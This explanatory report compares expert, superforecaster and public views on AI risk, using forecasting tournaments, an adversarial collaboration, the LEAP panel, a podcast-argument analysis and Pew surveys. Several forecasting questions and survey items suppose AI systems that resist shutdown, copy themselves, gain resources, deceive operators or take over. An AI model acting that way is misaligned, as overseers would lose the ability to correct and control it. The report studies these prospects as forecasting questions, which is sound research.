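- Both may come from something else, such as a person's friends or a taste for philosophical argument. The safety fellows in the sample learned the terms and worried about the risk as part of the same career.
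- The test may measure vocabulary more than understanding. Although most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that concern comes from ignorance of engineering. Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with thinking the risks overstated (−0.23), and accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

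One part of the survey could test whether warnings make people more concerned, because Field randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Those who read a warning did not become significantly more concerned than those who read the article. But respondents read for only a few minutes, and with fewer than 30 people per passage, Field could have missed a modest effect. A better test would give sceptics weeks to study the arguments and question people who accept them.

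### Eight weeks of structured debate

The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to that test in April and May 2023. It had already held a larger forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. Some readers blamed shallow discussion, so the institute recruited fewer people for the 2023 study and required more of each participant.

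*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended most of them.

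Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

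| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups barely converged, and only part of that convergence was due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

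Ignorance of the other side's arguments does not explain this disagreement well. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The sceptics' list of reasons for concern closely matched the concerned group's own list, including rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure to cut corners. The concerned group explained equally well why killing everyone would be hard. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people who can summarise an argument may not fully appreciate its strength.

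Other projects like this also often fail to produce agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on many different questions. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and most of the rest found it too complicated to say. Those scholars could often run a study to test their theories, whereas forecasters can't test predictions about the year 2100 by experiment.

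The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the numbers do not measure how many experts are sceptical or concerned. They are also not directly comparable with the AI Impacts figures. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would probably count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts question, but not as an existential catastrophe here. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think this kind of takeover was more likely.

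### How to value a crux

The project mainly aimed to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change what one of the disagreeing parties believes about the main issue. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030, and the participants made forecasts on the best few dozen.

A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. She also thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that by 2030 testers will find an AI system that can resist being shut down. If they find one, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 32 per cent. If they don't, it will fall to 16 per cent. To value the crux, multiply the probability of each outcome by how far that outcome would move her:

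0.25 × 12 points + 0.75 × 4 points = 6 points

Now suppose Maya thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI system will kill thousands of people by 2030, and that this would raise her estimate to 60 per cent. If it doesn't happen, her estimate will fall slightly, to 19.6 per cent. The value of this crux is 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 0.4, or 0.8 points. The event would shock her much more than a failed shutdown, but she expects to learn less by waiting to see whether it happens, because she is almost sure it won't.

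The best possible crux would establish with certainty whether the catastrophe was coming. By the same method, it would be worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20, or 32 points, to Maya, so the shutdown question is worth about a fifth of the maximum. A question is worth nothing if neither answer would change her estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data include a real example from a sceptic with the alias Eve. She gave a 15 per cent chance to a wave of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks, but her 3 per cent estimate of catastrophe would have stayed the same if the attacks had happened.

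Rosenberg and colleagues applied the same idea on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to proportional changes. A move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent therefore counts for more than in Maya's sums, because it doubles the estimated risk. They also calculated how much each answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant.

The table gives the median forecasts for some of the cruxes. The concerned group initially put the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.10 per cent.

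| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (concerned) | Risk of catastrophe if it happens (concerned) | Chance of event (sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts accept a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
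| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers go to war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI by 2030. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but sceptics thought it very unlikely. Most of the expected convergence came from the opposite result, where nobody found such abilities by 2030 and the concerned group lowered its estimate slightly, to about 23 per cent. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Some concerned participants would even find a positive result reassuring, since it would mean that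 evaluators had caught the problem in time.

The alignment question shows a deeper split. An accepted theoretical solution would remove almost all of the concerned group's fear but would not change the sceptics' level of concern. Sceptics gave little weight to theory, whether alarming or comforting, and wanted to see what real systems did. Each group's most valuable crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Christiano was one of the five named alignment researchers, and he showed little sign in his November 2026 lectures of having become less worried.

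In the mathematics row, the sceptics thought it *more* likely than the concerned group did that AI would solve novel problems by 2030, and neither group expected to change its mind much if it happened. Going by these forecasts, the recent mathematical results that Christiano cites would not have persuaded the sceptics that catastrophe was close.

Even the best near-term questions left most of the disagreement unresolved. For the median participant in each group, the most valuable crux was worth between 5 and 10 per cent of the crystal ball. Arithmetic partly explains this. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot, without contradiction, expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1 per cent, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1 per cent risk already amounts to 0.1 per cent.

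The individual rankings are uncertain. With eleven people in a group, one or two unusual answers can change the order, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the forecasts. The organisers also asked about events one at a time, so the study can't show how much more a sceptic's mind might change after several surprises than after any one of them.

### Disagreement about the long run

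The two groups agreed much more about AI's long-term direction than about its timing. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

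The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one of them at 30 per cent, close to the concerned group's 40 per cent.

This question changed both the time limit and the definition of disaster, so it cannot show whether the groups disagreed only about timing. Another question kept the 2100 deadline and changed only the definition, to AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. The less extreme definition raised the sceptics' estimate roughly tenfold but still left a huge gap. Much of that gap comes from what the two groups expected to happen this century.

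These expectations rested on different ideas about which history is relevant. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that a catastrophe would need many separate things to go wrong. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for humans to survive. Each side can find the other's scenario improbable because it depends on many steps. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle which comparison is better.

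### Are the disputes about facts or values?

Research could eventually bring experts closer if they disagree mainly about what AI will do, but it might not if they want different things. To test which is the case, Koçak and colleagues analysed 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They first released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

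Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into its premises, and a third model compared their work and produced a final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for premises that could not both be true. A disagreement counted as a "root" if settling the others would not resolve it.

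| Debate | Cause and effect | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and other existential risks | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The percentages are shares of the root disagreements, except the 33 per cent for values in the last row, which is a share of all the disagreements in that debate. Current facts were the most common kind of premise in arguments about existential risk, but the two sides rarely disagreed about them. They disagreed, for example, about whether AI would improve gradually and whether well-behaved AI systems could stop dangerous ones. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the disputes about extinction and jobs are mostly causal and predictive rather than moral.

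Two doctoral students checked whether the models had represented each speaker fairly, and accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. They did not check whether the models had correctly sorted the later disagreements into facts and values. That sorting matters because speakers often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value judgements from the rest of what the speaker said.

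Koçak and colleagues also point out that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion. This is weaker support than it seems, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for events that would change a probability, and a moral principle can't do that. Someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives has no reason to change their estimate of the odds.

Some disagreements fit neither heading. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning of AI catastrophe, reasons about a future moment when an AI system can deceive its operators. The two disagree about what counts as good evidence, as do the sceptics and the concerned group. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not distinguish this kind of dispute from the others.

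Values ought to matter more to people who worry most about present harms and concentrated power, and some of the podcast evidence suggests that they do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are about cause and effect, including whether the gains will reach most people, and two are about values, such as whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for those it hurts. Their disagreement is unusual, though, because values account for only 7 per cent of the root disagreements about jobs. Values came up far more often in the debate about AI companions, but the researchers had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions to compare, so the excess over what they expected could be due to chance.

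A bigger problem is that the method cannot capture this camp's main claim, which is about which topic governments should tackle first. Koçak and colleagues compared people only within a topic and told the models to ignore differences of emphasis. In one case, the models paired the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thinks talk of superhuman AI distracts from job losses, with the economist Paul Krugman, who thinks automation is no worse a threat than past changes. The models labelled the conclusions incompatible but found no clashing premises, because Krugman was discussing automation's effect on jobs and Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention.

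The finding holds up reasonably well for the narrower question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, where nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. It does not show that values are unimportant in deciding what to do about AI. The case for putting present harms first is partly moral, but it also includes predictions that economists can check, for instance that a few companies will capture most of the profits.

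People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the odds. One participant in the adversarial collaboration saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity, because both were far too high. The AI Impacts respondents, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, were split over how fast AI should advance. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose slower, 38 per cent chose faster, and 27 per cent chose the current speed.

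## Whose forecasts have been right so far

When experts still disagree after debating, a government can check whose predictions have come true. People who disagree about AI draw opposite lessons from the record of past forecasts. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, some participants argued that forecasters had a poor record on advanced AI, so nobody should trust a claim that it was close. Others argued that AI had recently improved faster than forecasters expected, so it might be closer than it looked. Some of that tournament's questions now have answers.

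### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats to humanity. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute said it hoped to learn how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over decades, and what happens when the two groups try to persuade each other.

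The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts and gave reasons for them, discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's. It could not wait until 2100 to pay anyone, so for years after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates:

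| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. But when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction, both groups gave AI the largest share.

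Few people changed their minds, as in the later adversarial collaboration. Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One recalled working with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that about 42 per cent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a major threat to humanity, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

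### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

By the second half of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The most surprising was that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in July 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The superforecasters had put the probability of a gold-medal result at 2.3 per cent, and the domain experts at 8.6 per cent.

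Forecasting researchers often measure such errors with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and anyone who answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. For the Olympiad question, the scores are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

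Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both are terrible scores. For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* gives superforecasters an average of 0.081 on a broad set of questions.

Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If you believe an event has a 10 per cent chance and say so, your expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If you say zero to sound decisive, or 20 per cent to sound worried, it rises to 0.10.

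One question is still weak evidence about a forecaster, since unlikely events sometimes happen. If AI had failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the domain experts 0.007, and the superforecasters would have looked slightly wiser. But they made the same kind of mistake on three standard tests of language models. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk ...*, the institute lists the probability that each group gave to the results AI achieved:

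| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If all four are treated as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the domain experts' is 0.58. Both groups did worse than random guessing would be expected to do, although the experts' forecasts were closer to the outcome on all four.

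The tournament's climate questions suggest that experts are not always the best forecasters in their own subject. Domain experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected $3.50 a kilogram, and it was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

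The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions resolved so far. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

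Eliezer Yudkowsky did better on the Olympiad question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he put the chance of a gold medal at 16 per cent, for a Brier score of 0.71, while Christiano thought it less likely. So even people who feared a catastrophe disagreed about how soon AI would master school mathematics.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute then divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI than the others. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

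*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports a similar result from a separate survey. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the advances of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid improvement on benchmarks and still think transformative AI is far off, because they consider benchmarks weak evidence of the abilities it would need. That person could agree with someone who expects transformative AI soon about next year's test scores, yet make a very different forecast for 2040.

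Given these results, nobody can yet settle the argument about extinction by pointing to their own short-run record. The results are weaker evidence that no link exists, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI, while others were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. Many were also about unlikely events that did not happen, and almost any cautious person scores well on those.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress may still matter, because their estimates of risk partly depended on when they expected advanced AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the median domain expert's rose from 2 to 6 per cent. If the superforecasters came to expect AGI sooner,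 they should worry more, but most of their disagreement with the experts would remain.

Karger and colleagues found that participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people may look for evidence that supports their existing views, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. A worried expert could argue instead that if AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people, someone who fears it has no reason to make unusual forecasts for the years before then.

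Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, seemed to favour the sceptics. The fifth of domain experts who scored best put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24 per cent, far below the 3 per cent for all domain experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. They were no better at predicting the experts' forecasts.

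Future results will only partly show which group forecasts better. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 3 per cent will earn a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38 per cent will earn 0.00001. The difference is too small to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Some critics therefore consider extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy. The tournament's next large group of questions, due in 2030, will include some that have observable answers and on which the groups differ. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and domain experts at 9 per cent.

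AI systems could build a forecasting record faster than people can, because they can easily forecast thousands of questions. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In a summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters finished just ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but Wilson found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Alexander thinks researchers still have to learn how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions. The same doubt applies to human superforecasters, who earned their reputation mostly by forecasting politics and economics up to two years ahead.

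### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to track how opinions change as AI does. Unlike a tournament, which records opinions once, the panel surveys the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts. For one early survey, the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists replies from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists, 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

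The LEAP panel has roughly nine times as many people as the group of AI experts in the 2022 tournament, and a wider range of expertise. Its questions cover AI's abilities, how people use it, and its effects on science, work, security and the economy. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that in the first three surveys, experts expected much faster progress than the public did but differed little from superforecasters.

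Such surveys are easy to misread, and the institute's first report did so. One question asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement about AI, but the report presented their answers as ordinary probabilities. Expecting a quarter of the panel to choose an outcome is different from giving that outcome a 25% chance. A reader noticed the mistake, and comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute corrected its report.

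The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) give results from two surveys between April and June 2026. The table shows some of the differences between groups.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take people eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
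| Chance by 2050 that AI causes an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share who expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The first two rows give medians. The public expected slower progress and fewer serious accidents than the other groups, but was also less hopeful about AI's overall effect. Superforecasters were the most optimistic about that effect, even though they thought a serious accident was more likely than the other groups did.

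In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the domain experts did, but the panel's superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than its experts. The comparison is loose, because many of the panel's experts are economists and policy researchers, but the panel's own superforecasters have also raised their expectations. The institute asks people to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

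The institute defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms at least 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if it did arrive, an even chance that it would do so by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), so it would be a mistake to quote 2050 as the date by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not.

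The panel's experts are far less worried about a catastrophe than the people who warn of it most loudly. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they put the chance of AI causing the deaths of a tenth of humanity at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at roughly 50 per cent if companies race ahead. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and he was speaking five months after the survey closed, but those differences can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

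### The panel's forecasts in late 2026

Some of the panel's forecasts already look too slow. In August and September 2025, the experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. They put it at 20 per cent by 2030, according to AIGazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and 60 per cent by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Claude helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, which gives the 20 per cent forecast a Brier score of 0.64.

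Progress on software has also been quick. In April 2026, the best AI system had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take people an hour and a half. The median expert on the panel forecast that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at three hours and six minutes. If that figure kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates for software tasks in Dan Williams's account, it would pass eight hours around February 2027. If it doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours in October 2026. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030.

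By December 2026, the strongest AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The superforecasters' date of 2028 now looks late as well, although this evidence is not a measured success rate of 80 per cent.

Checking forecasts long before their deadlines can mislead, though. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled in 2026 only if it has already happened. The open questions may include many events that forecasters thought likely but that will never happen, so anyone who scores only the early results will find forecasters too cautious. The software forecast for the end of 2026 and the tournament's questions about 2024 do not have this problem.

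Other people have overestimated how quickly AI would advance. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and judged four wrong. Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei expected it to write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its tally doesn't measure how accurate experts are in general.

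Still, three of those four failures were about AI's use in ordinary work, whereas the tournament's forecasters mostly went wrong on test scores. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's abilities can improve quickly while its effects arrive slowly. The panel will provide a better test, as AIGazine reports that its experts expect AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, up from 4.1 per cent when they answered.

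Forecasts about governments can be hard to score even when something relevant happens. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. Anyone who predicted that governments would soon intervene could reasonably feel vindicated, but the forecast remains open.

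### Scenarios for 2030

Governments planning for 2030 cannot wait to see which forecasters were right. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, therefore uses the OECD's four scenarios alongside the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

The report's summary describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030, without identifying the most likely one. Progress could slow or stop if developers run short of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

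Officials can use probabilities to decide how much weight to give an outcome, and scenarios to understand what that outcome would be like. For example, a government might plan to spend five years retraining office workers as programmers. If AI stagnates, the plan may work well. If AI keeps improving, the new programmers may graduate into a shrinking profession, and if progress accelerates, the course may be obsolete before the first class finishes. Even without knowing the odds, an official can see that a shorter course, which the government could revise each year, would be safer.

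Scenarios can also help people plan without agreeing on probabilities. Two ministers who disagree about whether rapid progress has a 5 or a 50 per cent chance can still agree on what they would need if it happened, such as a way to restrict a dangerous model within days. But they will need the odds to decide how much money to set aside. A set of scenarios can also make remote possibilities look as likely as ordinary ones, because each gets its own description. Vivid detail makes this worse, because each added detail often makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written.

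Forecasters can combine the two methods by estimating probabilities within a scenario. In the panel's survey on major risks, experts considered one scenario in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
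|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both reasoned that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. With answers like these, a government that changed its view of AI progress could also update its view of the danger without a new survey.

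Each scenario also comes with signs that it has begun. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report described its fastest scenario, for which the sign to watch for was AI speeding up AI research. Nine months later, METR reported that this was happening at Anthropic.

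## How far public opinion differs from expert opinion

Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected slower progress and less benefit from it than the experts did. The Pew Research Center made a more detailed comparison in 2024, asking 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported that 56 per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The two groups gave almost the same answers to other questions, including those about regulation.

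### How Pew found its experts

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so Pew's researchers compiled a list of authors and speakers from 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to meetings on AI ethics and trade events for businesses. The researchers found email addresses for 7,933 people who appeared to live in the United States and invited them all to take part. About 12 per cent of the people on the list did.

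Of those who replied, 74 per cent were men, 66 per cent worked at a college or university, and 21 per cent worked at a private company. Two in five of these experts were students. Pew did not weight their answers, because it had no reliable figures on the whole profession. The percentages therefore describe only the people who replied, and AI researchers in general could be more hopeful or less hopeful.

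The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Of the panellists invited to this survey, 91 per cent responded, but the response rate falls to 3 per cent when it counts everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population in age, education, party and other characteristics. This makes the public sample more representative of Americans than the expert sample is of AI experts.

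### Where the groups disagree

The table gives the share of each group who expected AI to have a positive or negative effect over the next 20 years.

| Effect on | Experts: positive | Experts: negative | Public: positive | Public: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 56% | 15% | 17% | 35% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 9% | 23% | 36% |
| The economy | 69% | 9% | 21% | 31% |
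| Medical care | 84% | 4% | 44% | 19% |
| School education | 61% | 20% | 24% | 34% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 28% | 20% | 39% |

Nearly everyone else expected equal good and harm or was unsure. Some of the figures for negative views are sums of two rounded percentages, so they may be off by one percentage point.

News reports usually compare only the shares of experts and the public who gave positive answers, which makes the public look more hostile than it was. Some 21 per cent of Americans expected AI to help the economy, 31 per cent expected it to do damage, and almost half gave a mixed answer or said they didn't know. On medical care, more than twice as many Americans expected AI to help as to do harm.

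The gap was even wider when Pew asked people whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally. Among the experts, 76 per cent said benefit and 15 per cent said harm. Among the public, 24 per cent said benefit, 43 per cent said harm, and a third were unsure.

The public was also more likely than experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (64 per cent against 39), but this pattern did not hold for every occupation. In both groups, 73 per cent expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about jobs for truck drivers, where 62 per cent expected fewer against 33 per cent of the public, and for lawyers. The public was more pessimistic about teachers and doctors. Many experts evidently thought that AI could eliminate a lot of jobs and still improve work for most people.

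The two groups even disagreed about how common AI already was. Almost 80 per cent of the experts thought people in the US interacted with AI several times a day or more, but only 27 per cent of the public said they did. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people aren't always aware when they are dealing with AI. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the public misses AI that experts would notice.

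### Where they agree

| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on elections | 61% | 50% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the news people get | 56% | 51% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
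| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | 58% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The experts were slightly more pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on elections and news. They were also as likely to fear weak regulation as to expect AI to benefit the country. These opinions are compatible, since someone can think that AI will do a great deal of good and that the good depends on strict rules.

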